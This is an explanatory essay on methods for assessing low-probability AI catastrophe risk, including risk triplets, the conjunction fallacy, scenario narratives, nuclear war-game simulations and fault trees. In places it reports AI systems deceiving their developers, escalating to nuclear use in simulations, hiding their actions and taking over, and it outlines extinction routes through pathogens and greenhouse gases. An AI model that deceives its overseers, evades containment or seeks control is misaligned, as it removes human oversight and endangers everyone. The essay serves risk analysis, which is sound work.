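# Analytical methods for assessing low-probability risks from advanced AI

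## What it means to assess a risk that has not yet occurred

Risk assessment means working out, before a decision, what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Engineers developed much of the practice for nuclear reactors and aircraft, where the worst accidents almost never happen. Researchers now apply it to advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems such as large language models and the more autonomous agents that developers build on them. Some of these researchers fear that such systems could help a small group make a biological weapon, or could act against the people who run them in ways that nobody can stop. No catastrophe of either kind has happened, so analysts can't count past cases the way an insurer counts house fires. They have to work out which events would lead to a catastrophe, in what order, and how likely each one looks on the evidence.

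People disagree about how far such reasoning can go, and some of the disagreement is about what words mean. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that a committee of risk analysts spent four years trying to define "risk", then gave up and advised each author to pick a definition and explain it.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, and harm is the damage itself, such as deaths, injuries or lost money. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) illustrated the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. They added that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

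For AI, the hazard is typically a dangerous capability of a system. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that most published attempts to estimate AI risk go no further than measuring capabilities. The causal pathway is the sequence of events and conditions that leads from the hazard to the harm. For example, a system might be able to talk a novice through making a pathogen. For anyone to die as a result, somebody has to want to use the system that way, get past the developer's safeguards, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release a pathogen that then spreads. A high score on a virology test is evidence mainly about the start of that sequence.

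### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick proposed that anyone who asks about a risk is really asking three things: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One answer is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. The risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

They formally define a hazard as the set of scenario and damage pairs, without the probabilities. Kaplan later gave an example of a triplet in which the scenario was a fire or explosion, the likelihood was 0.01%, and the consequences were $100,000 of damage, two injuries and a damaged reputation. As this example suggests, the damage x can have several components.

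Suppose an analyst has found three mutually exclusive ways an AI system might kill people over the next ten years.

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | 11.1% |
| B | 1% | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| C | 0.1% | 10,000,000 | 0.1% |

The last column is a running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotting this total against the number of deaths gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve, which shows the chance of a loss of a given size or worse.

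Many engineers reduce all this to one figure. TU Delft's online textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives the usual formula, probability multiplied by consequence, which for the table comes to 1 + 10 + 10,000 = 10,011 expected deaths. Kaplan and Garrick found that formula misleading and preferred to speak of probability *and* consequence. I think this table, like any such table, supports their view, because no scenario in it has a death toll anywhere near 10,011 and the most likely result, at 88.9%, is that nobody dies.

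No list of scenarios is complete, and critics of an early American study of reactor accidents said they worried most about the scenarios it had missed. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category to the list and giving it a probability too. We always have one piece of evidence about this category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet, since any scenario that had occurred would be listed separately. This evidence carries some weight for reactors, because many plants have operated for many years. It carries much less for AI systems that are a few years old and change with every release, so a large share of the total risk from AI could belong in the "other" category.

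### Frequency and degree of belief

The p in the triplet stands for probability, which nobody can define meaningfully without referring to its different types, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *SRA Glossary* (2020). Two of these types matter for AI catastrophes.

A frequency is the share of repeated trials in which something happens. Anyone can check how often a coin landed heads in 10,000 tosses. A degree of belief is a person's confidence in a claim, given what they know, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kaplan and Garrick used frequencies to calibrate degrees of belief. Suppose a blindfolded person is about to draw a coupon from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Their confidence that the number will be 632 or lower is defined as 0.632. Somebody who gives a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow has the same confidence that it will win, even though the race will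 happen only once.

Frequencies cannot give the probability of a single event. Richard von Mises, a strict frequentist, held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for one person (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Interpretations of Probability*, 2002). A frequency needs a class of similar cases, and the choice of class changes the answer. A man's chance of reaching 80, for example, depends on whether he is classed as a male or as a non-smoker. The difficulty is worse with AI because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, and the wider classes people use instead support opposite conclusions. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a study in which the participants most worried about AI cited the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

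So only degree of belief applies directly to an unprecedented event. Kaplan made the same distinction, using frequency for situations that repeat and probability for a "one shot" situation such as a mission to Mars. Frequencies can still inform parts of the assessment. For example, an evaluator can put a dangerous request to an AI system a thousand times and count how often the system complies. That count is evidence about one step of one pathway, and the evaluator or someone else still has to judge the other steps and pathways.

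Kaplan and Garrick, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, held that two rational people with exactly the same evidence must assign the same probability. On this view, a degree of belief depends on the evidence, not on personal opinion or temperament. I would call that an ideal rather than a description of how people assign probabilities. The axioms of probability govern how probabilities combine but, according to the Stanford encyclopedia entry, place almost no limits on which values to start from.

 

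### Randomness and ignorance

Analysts also distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) suggest classifying uncertainty as epistemic if the analyst sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better analysis, and as aleatory otherwise.

Lohn shows the two together in a die with six faces, of which you have seen three. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? One in three of the faces you have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate. If the question is how much confidence the evidence positively supports, the answer is 1/6, because you know of only one star. And if the question is how far a star remains possible, the answer is 4/6, because only two faces are certainly blank. (Lohn builds on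 the last two answers to propose measures other than probability.)

The uncertainty about the hidden faces is epistemic, because turning the die over would resolve it. The roll would still be random. Kaplan and Garrick represent both kinds of uncertainty by assigning a probability to each possible frequency. The long-run frequency of stars must be 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on whether the hidden faces hold none, one, two or three. If you treat each hidden face as equally likely to be starred or blank, those four cases have probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and the average frequency is 5/12, or about 42%. The estimate of 33% from the visible faces used the same evidence but a different assumption about the unseen ones.

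Most of the possible outcomes of advanced AI are unknown. Touzet and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of historical data and to outside researchers often lacking access to the systems. They add that developers produce a system's inner workings by optimisation on huge amounts of data rather than designing them part by part, so even developers cannot fully explain its behaviour. Laboratory tests do not establish what a system will do elsewhere. Lohn cites evidence that AI models keep up a deception 85% of the time, which is a usable frequency, but experts still do not know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

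Kaplan and Garrick argued that when data run short, probability is the only tool left. Lohn disagrees, and thinks a single probability hides the analysts' ignorance, which they should report separately. They would presumably all agree that a probability of 1/3 reflects a different state of knowledge for the half-seen die than for a die known to have two stars.

### Combining probabilities

An unprecedented catastrophe has no past frequency, so analysts calculate its probability from the probabilities of the events that would make it up. An ordinary die can illustrate the rules for combining them.

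The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B assuming A has occurred. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). The chance of rolling a 1 on a fair die is 1/6, but given that the roll is odd, it is 1/3.

Rearranging that definition gives the chain rule, which is the rule for "and":

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Half of all die rolls are odd, and two of the three odd numbers are below 4, so the probability that a roll is both odd and below 4 is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Multiplying the two unconditional probabilities, 1/2 × 1/2, incorrectly gives 1/4, because a roll is more likely to be below 4 if it is odd. Multiplying them this way works only for independent events, where one event doesn't change the probability of the other.

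For "or", add the probabilities and subtract the overlap, which the sum has counted twice:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The probability that the roll is odd or below 4 is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

In an AI risk model, "and" joins the steps of one pathway, and "or" joins different pathways to the same harm. If there is a 10% chance that some group tries to build a weapon with AI's help in the next decade, and a 5% chance that it succeeds if it tries, that pathway has a probability of 0.5%. If a second pathway has a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one of them occurs is at most 1.5%. Adding steps to a pathway can only lower its probability, and adding pathways can only raise the total, so an analyst's choice of what to list affects the result even before the analyst considers any evidence.

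### Which harm, and by when

Some of the large-scale harms at issue would come from misuse, where people use AI for cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, or large-scale manipulation. Others would come from loss of control, where AI systems pursue ends that their operators did not intend and nobody manages to stop them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) covers these domains and excludes more diffuse harms, such as disruption of the labour market. Extinction is a possible outcome of either misuse or loss of control, though many cases of either would be far less severe.

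A probability of "AI catastrophe" therefore means little until someone specifies the outcome and the period. Even the simplest definition of risk in Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) is the probability that a system fails within a given time frame. Murray and colleagues aim for claims of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages", which later events could at least count against. The period matters a lot because a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year grows to about 7% over 75 years (1 − 0.999⁷⁵), if it stays constant and the years are independent.

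The outcome that an estimate refers to can also change within a text. Lohn applies one estimate of 25% first to "existential catastrophes" and later to extinction by 2100. These are different events under the definition many writers use, which counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as existential even if people survive it.

That 25% came from a group already concerned about AI. A group of sceptics in the same study gave 0.1%, and in another study the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record of predictions) put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. So people disagree about whether these are low-probability risks at all. But they agree that the risks have no precedent, which creates the same problems whether someone is defending 25% or 0.1%.

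Even if the low figures are right, a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction in a world of eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. Scenario C in the table similarly supplied nearly all the expected deaths despite being the least likely. Other industries guard against far smaller probabilities. Murray and colleagues report that American aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and there the loss is one aircraft. The comparison is loose because the units differ, but it shows that regulators do not dismiss a risk merely because its probability is small.

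Kaplan and Garrick's warning about multiplying probability by consequence applies here too. Losing eight million people for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everyone have the same expected toll, but only the second could leave nobody to recover. Kaplan and Garrick also held that a risk can be judged acceptable or unacceptable only alongside the costs and benefits of the alternatives. The expected toll is only as reliable as the probability estimate. If the evidence cannot distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, the expected toll could equally be eight thousand.

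## How risk analysis differs from scenario narratives and simulations

In Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, each scenario is listed with its probability and the damage it would cause. Most people use "scenario" to mean something more detailed, such as a narrative of how events might unfold or the starting position of a war game. Narratives and simulations are both useful for studying AI catastrophes, but neither produces a probability that a catastrophe will occur, though readers often think it does.

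This section compares the methods using one example. Armed forces already use AI to help staff interpret intelligence and weigh options. In a crisis, such a system might recommend a nuclear strike that leaders would not otherwise have ordered. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", Kenneth Payne of King's College London said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He expects AI to influence decisions earlier, by advising human strategists and shaping their discussions.

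### The risk as a story

In March 2031 a naval blockade brings two nuclear powers close to war. One president's staff have relied on the same AI system for two years, and it has correctly predicted every move by the other side. With six hours left before an ultimatum expires, the system ranks a small nuclear strike on a fleet at sea above every other option. The president, who has barely slept, approves the strike. The other side's system classifies it as the first of several and recommends retaliating before the others arrive.

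Every event in this story is possible, and each helps explain the next. A good story is evidence that a course of events is coherent. It can also help an analyst notice something they might have missed, such as how much trust two years of accurate advice would build. But the date, the blockade, the ultimatum and the tired president are all extra conditions. By the chain rule, each condition that isn't certain makes the story less probable, even though it may make the story easier to believe.

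Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named this mistake the conjunction fallacy. It violates the rule that P(A and B) can never exceed P(B). In their best-known example, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". When the experimenters described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the two correctly.

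A plausible cause can have the same effect as a fitting description. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man drawn at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of the students, 58% chose the second answer. In another version, the person over 55 was another man, unrelated to the first, which removed the link between age and heart attacks. The share of students making the error fell to 29%.

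Professional forecasters made a similar error about world politics. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations in 1983. Everyone answered on the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together, which is more than three times as high for an event that cannot be more probable. (These are geometric means, which a few very large answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.)

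Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. Suppose a forecaster thinks an invasion has a 0.5% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 40% chance of ending diplomatic relations. The probability of both is 0.2%. Someone who starts from the 40% and adjusts downwards will probably stop too early.

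No forecaster saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. The first group may have given too low a figure because they had not thought of an invasion, in which case the added detail corrected an oversight. That could explain part of the gap, but not the heart-attack results, where each student saw both statements side by side. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors disappear when the questions are about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the dispute. Gigerenzer's remedy works better for heart attacks than for an event that can happen only once.

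Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible. They objected to using them as the main way of assessing probability. The conjunction fallacy was one reason. Another was that scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. People can therefore overestimate the probability of each story they hear and still underestimate that of the outcome, because they haven't heard most of the ways it could happen. For example, leaders might also use a nuclear weapon because an AI system misread a radar signal or because someone fed it forged intelligence, and showing that the blockade story is far-fetched would not rule out either.

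The best-known scenario narrative about AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company month by month as AI systems take over its research. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the systems deceive their developers and eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time and people stay in control. Separate forecasts by the same authors give probability distributions for some of the developments, but the narrative contains so many specific claims that the chance of all of them coming true is practically zero.

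In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the predictions for 2025. They judged that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in the story, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. This tested the early chapters, whose predictions could have been much less accurate. It could not test whether AI systems would later deceive their developers, or whether a takeover would follow, because the story places those events after 2025. A story with the same predictions for 2025 and a harmless ending would have received the same grades.

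### The risk as a simulation

In a simulation, rules determine what happens next, and the author has to accept the result. One kind is the agent-based model, in which an analyst writes rules of behaviour for many simulated people, firms or states and lets them interact. A very small model of the nuclear case might have two states and ten levels of escalation, from a diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. Each state's AI adviser recommends a response one level above the rival's last move, and each leader always agrees. The crisis reaches all-out nuclear war within ten turns, although nobody intended it. If the advisers instead recommend matching the rival's last move, the crisis stays at the first level.

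Both results follow with certainty from the simulation's rules. The first is useful because it shows how war could result from advice that looks moderate at every turn. Its relevance to real crises depends on whether real advisers and leaders behave like the simulated ones, which more runs of the simulation cannot show. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, deriving three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Turning such an indicator into a probability of catastrophe would require further assumptions about how the two are connected.

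War games use people instead of programmed agents. In one exercise, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior security advisers to an American president and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, AI controlled robots, drones, and water and power supplies. The participants found that they badly needed to know who was behind the attack, which is useful for a government to learn in advance. But the organisers assumed the attack as a starting point, so the game cannot be evidence of how likely one is.

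*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which the AI models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and neither player saw the other's choice before making its own. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

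Lohn cites this as a case of AI models advocating tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. But the models played the leaders rather than advising them, and no human could overrule the models' decisions. The 95% is the share of games, 20 out of 21, in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, meaning threats and alerts. Counted by player, tactical use occurred in 86% of games for Claude, 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2, or 32 of the 42 sides played. The 95% in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to nuclear signalling by both sides, which also occurred in 20 of the 21 games.

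None of these percentages is the probability of nuclear use in a real crisis, partly because the game's scoring rewards escalation. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that their training may be responsible, but under these rules a concession also tends to lose territory.

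The percentages also depend on the choice of scenarios. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. If nine in ten of its games had had no deadline, the same behaviour would have produced an overall rate of 25% instead of 64%. The program also added accidents, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. These accidents caused two of the three cases of strategic nuclear war, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

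Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings. Playing 21,000 would fix that problem, but Lohn points out that experts would still not know how real crises will develop, how much a world with several major powers differs from the two-sided world of 1958 to 1962, or how far leaders will defer to AI.

The simulation is better evidence about the AI models themselves. GPT-5.2 looked restrained until it faced a deadline, so a developer who tested it only in open-ended scenarios could have misjudged its safety. Payne observed this change in behaviour, whereas a novelist could only have invented it. He also says simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. He cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which AI models handled a crisis between the United States and China more aggressively than national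 security experts did.

### The risk as conditions and probabilities

To estimate the same risk, an analyst first specifies the outcome and the period, for example that within ten years a state uses a nuclear weapon that it would not have used without an AI system's recommendation. The analyst then lists the conditions for this outcome and gives each one a conditional probability. The numbers in this table are invented.

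| Condition | Probability, given the conditions above |
|---|---|
| A crisis leads a nuclear-armed state to consider using a nuclear weapon | 20% |
| Its leaders receive advice on the decision from an AI system | 50% |
| The system recommends using a weapon | 10% |
| The leaders use one, and would not have done so otherwise | 2% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. The table omits the blockade and the tired president because the outcome doesn't depend on them. It covers every story in which these four things happen, including the blockade story. It leaves out routes that don't involve a recommendation, such as the misread radar signal, and an analyst would have to add those separately. Engineers use diagrams called fault trees and event trees for this work.

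Payne's simulation is mainly relevant to the third row. Using the 95% there without adjustment would give a result of 0.19%, or about 1 in 500. Even that would probably be too high, because leaders would soon learn to ignore a system that nearly always recommended nuclear weapons, which would lower the fourth figure.

The result is evidence of how likely the outcome is *if* the conditions and the numbers are right. Its main advantage over the story is that people who disagree can say which row they would change and see how much difference it makes. A risk analyst still needs the story, or something like it, to find the rows. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that an effective approach combines scenario building with an estimate of how likely and how severe each pathway is. They find that most work on catastrophic AI risk has remained qualitative,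 producing increasingly sophisticated scenarios but few ways of assigning probabilities to them, which makes it hard to decide which dangers to tackle first.

Analysts often don't trust single numbers like those in the table, so they give each row a range and use Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a value at random from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. People also call this simulation, and can easily mistake it for an experiment. Suppose the analyst thinks the last figure in the table is equally likely to be 0.2%, 2% or 20%, and keeps the other rows fixed. Each draw gives a total of 0.002%, 0.02% or 0.2%, and the average is about 0.074%.

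That average is nearly four times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the 20% case, so the analyst knows which assumption to investigate. But the computer is drawing from ranges the analyst chose. A million draws would estimate the average more precisely than a thousand, but would not show whether 20% was a sensible value to include.

### RAND's extinction study

Some work falls between these types. In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he tried with an engineer and a mathematician to work out what it would take for AI to kill every human being. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) described the project as a war game with three simulations,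 but it had no players or rules of play.

The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but failing to find one would not prove it. The team considered only whether AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try to. They did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

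They examined three technologies, starting with nuclear weapons. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

The team was more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality of nearly 100%, and that AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI would have to infect or kill in some other way.

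The third technology was deliberate climate change. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can produce much more powerful greenhouse gases on a large scale, and these last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The AI would have to produce them without being stopped by international monitoring.

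Vermeer's team also identified four things that AI would need in any of these cases:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without human support after society began to collapse.

Vermeer's team concluded that an attempt by AI to cause human extinction would fail without all four capabilities. They found that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. They gave no probability. Vermeer says forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, but his team doubted that such predictions were much use for policy.

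The team described two routes that might work, which counts against the original hypothesis. The hypothesis holds, if at all, only because it includes the word "conclusively". The study resembles the first half of a risk analysis in that it identifies pathways and conditions but gives no estimates. It goes further than a scenario narrative because a list of necessary conditions sets an upper limit on the probability. By the conjunction rule, extinction by AI cannot be more likely than the least likely of the four conditions. For example, someone who gave a 3% chance to AI ever acquiring the objective of extinction could give at most a 3% chance to extinction by AI.

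The ceiling holds only if the conditions are necessary, and the first may not be. An AI system might produce those greenhouse gases for some other purpose, regardless of the result. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, because each would be immensely challenging to carry out. That is a good argument against a careless accident, but a weaker one against a determined system causing the same harm while pursuing a different goal.

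The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on these dangers, called the study's main conclusion vastly overconfident. It objected, among other things, that a very advanced AI would have no reason to confine itself to three technologies that human analysts had thought of. The objection is correct in that analysing three routes does not give the risk from all routes, and the rest belong in the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed. But it would apply equally to any list, and it does not show that an easier route exists.

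A more specific objection was that those who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population. An AI might similarly take control first and then, if it wanted extinction, cause it by any means and over any length of time. The example is weaker than it looks, because the German army had already invaded the Netherlands. Britain did not surrender, although bombing killed around 40,000 civilians there in 1940 and 1941.

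However, the argument does not depend on Rotterdam. Vermeer's team treated isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction by disease, and an AI that already governed the world could spend decades looking for them. It would also have much less need to persuade anyone or hide anything. It would still need a reason to want everyone dead, or at least to not care if they died, and it would have to keep itself running without people. The Observatory therefore has a good case that the study omitted an important pathway, in which a takeover comes first and makes several later conditions easier to meet. The Observatory did not estimate how likely such a takeover is, and it conceded that calculation could do little to prove or disprove such a scenario.

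## Mapping the causal pathways to a catastrophe

The table for the nuclear example covers only one route to the harm. Once an analyst adds others, some routes will share conditions and some conditions will have several possible causes. A simple table cannot show this, so engineers draw trees instead. A fault tree works backwards from a harm to the combinations of causes that would produce it, while an event tree works forwards from one event to its possible outcomes.

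### Building a fault tree

Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault trees in 1962, to analyse the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, according to Rausand (2005). The analyst begins by defining the system, its boundaries and the top event, which is the harm being analysed. The analyst then asks what could directly cause the top event, what could cause each of those causes, and so on down to "basic events" that the analyst chooses not to divide further. A gate connects each level to the one above. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

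Suppose a waterworks lets an AI agent decide how much chlorine to add to the water. A simple limiter on the pump blocks any single dose above a fixed maximum. The top event is a dangerous dose entering the supply during the next year. The probabilities in this example are invented.

```
Dangerous dose enters the supply
└─ AND
   ├─ A: the agent orders a dangerous dose (0.1)
   └─ OR: the limiter is out of action
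      ├─ B: it has broken (0.02)
      └─ C: staff have switched it off for maintenance (0.05)
```

If the three events are independent, the calculation starts at the bottom. The probability that the limiter is out of action is 0.02 + 0.05 − (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.069. The AND gate multiplies this by 0.1, so the probability of the harm is 0.0069, or about 1 in 145. (Independence would fail if the agent could switch off the limiter itself, because A and C would then tend to happen together.)

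A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. {A, B, C} is a cut set, but either B or C could be removed and the remaining events would still be enough. A cut set is minimal if removing any event would make it insufficient. The minimal cut sets here are {A, B} and {A, C}, with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.005. Adding these gives 0.007, which slightly overestimates the probability of the top event because both cut sets can occur at once.

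Minimal cut sets are useful even without numbers. A cut set with only one event would mean that a single failure could cause the harm. This tree has no such set, but A appears in both sets, so preventing A would prevent the harm. The table shows how other single changes would affect the original 0.69%.

| Event | Harm if the event never happens | Harm if its probability halves | Harm if its probability falls by one percentage point |
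|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0.345% | 0.621% |
| B | 0.5% | 0.595% | 0.595% |
| C | 0.2% | 0.445% | 0.592% |

Eliminating or halving A lowers the risk more than doing the same to either of the other events. But if the waterworks can only cut one event's probability by one percentage point, C is the best choice by a small margin. A starts at 10%, so a single point makes little difference to it. The manager therefore needs to know what each improvement would cost as well as where the event sits in the tree.

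### Event trees and the Reactor Safety Study

An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches on whether each safeguard works, in order. Here the initiating event is A, the agent ordering a dangerous dose. Suppose there is a second safeguard after the limiter: staff notice the chlorine level and close the supply before the water reaches anyone's home. They are too late 20% of the time.

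| Limiter | Staff | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the dose | Not needed | No harm | 0.0931 |
| Out of action | Close the supply in time | Wasted water | 0.00552 |
| Out of action | Too late | Dangerous water reaches homes | 0.00138 |

The probabilities of the three outcomes add up to 0.1, the probability of the initiating event. The event tree distinguishes a nuisance from a poisoning, which a fault tree with a single top event does not. But the event tree does not show why the limiter is out of action. The probability of 0.069 for that branch comes from the OR gate in the fault tree.

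The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the early American study whose critics worried about the accidents it had missed, joined the two kinds of tree in this way. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of either method to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. A modern reactor had thousands of safety components. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Norman Rasmussen, the nuclear engineer whom the government recruited in 1972, thought that computers, fault trees and a growing body of operating data would let him add up the probabilities of innumerable chains of failures.

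An event tree in a nuclear reactor safety study might begin with a loss of coolant. The tree branches on whether a safety system or an operator does what the situation requires, and the branches end in outcomes such as a safe shutdown or a damaged core. For each safety system, a fault tree traces failure back to the components. The analyst uses the components' failure probabilities to calculate the system's, then enters the result in the event tree. Nuclear engineers still divide the work this way. In EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, part of the safety analysis for a British reactor design, fault trees supply the probability that a system fails its task, and the final result is a frequency of core damage per reactor per year.

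*A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, a website by the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, suggests several possible initiating events. A hostile user might get past a system's safeguards, further training might change its behaviour, the system might make a mistake about something important, or its capabilities might suddenly jump. An event tree could start from any of these, but the probabilities of later events in the tree would rarely come from operating data.

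### ASI-PATH

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a much larger harm. Their risk model, ASI-PATH, concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It covers one scenario with five steps:

1. People create a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software.
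2. The seed AI improves itself, starting a "takeoff" of more and more intelligent AIs.
3. The takeoff produces one or more superintelligences.
4. A superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world completely.
5. It uses that advantage to cause a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction.

The fault tree turns this sequence into conditions. The catastrophe occurs if a superintelligence gains a decisive advantage *and* acts unsafely, and each of these has three conditions of its own.

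| Gaining a decisive advantage | Acting unsafely |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through takeoff is possible | Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail |
| Somebody creates a seed AI | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters the superintelligence |

All six conditions must hold, so preventing any one of them would prevent this catastrophe. Some look easier to prevent than others. Nobody can change whether superintelligence is physically possible, and Barrett and Baum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nothing could deter a superintelligence with a decisive advantage.

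The result also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its own future is not catastrophic in itself. Someone who thinks it is could delete the right-hand column, and the probability of catastrophe would stay the same or rise.

Further down, the tree has many OR gates. For example, a seed AI might have a new design or be an emulation of a human brain, which would require scanning a brain, converting the scan to digital form and running it. Several gates also have an "other" branch, much like the category Kaplan and Garrick proposed for missing scenarios.

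It can be hard to tell whether an OR gate or an AND gate is right. Containment in ASI-PATH includes limits on takeoff and measures to hold back a superintelligence afterwards. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the takeoff limits fail "or if superintelligence containment fails", which implies an OR gate. But their next sentence describes a takeoff followed by a failure to contain the result, which requires both layers to fail. The AND gate makes more sense, because without a takeoff there would be no superintelligence to contain. If each layer had an independent 20% chance of failing, the probability that containment fails would be 36% with an OR gate and 4% with an AND gate.

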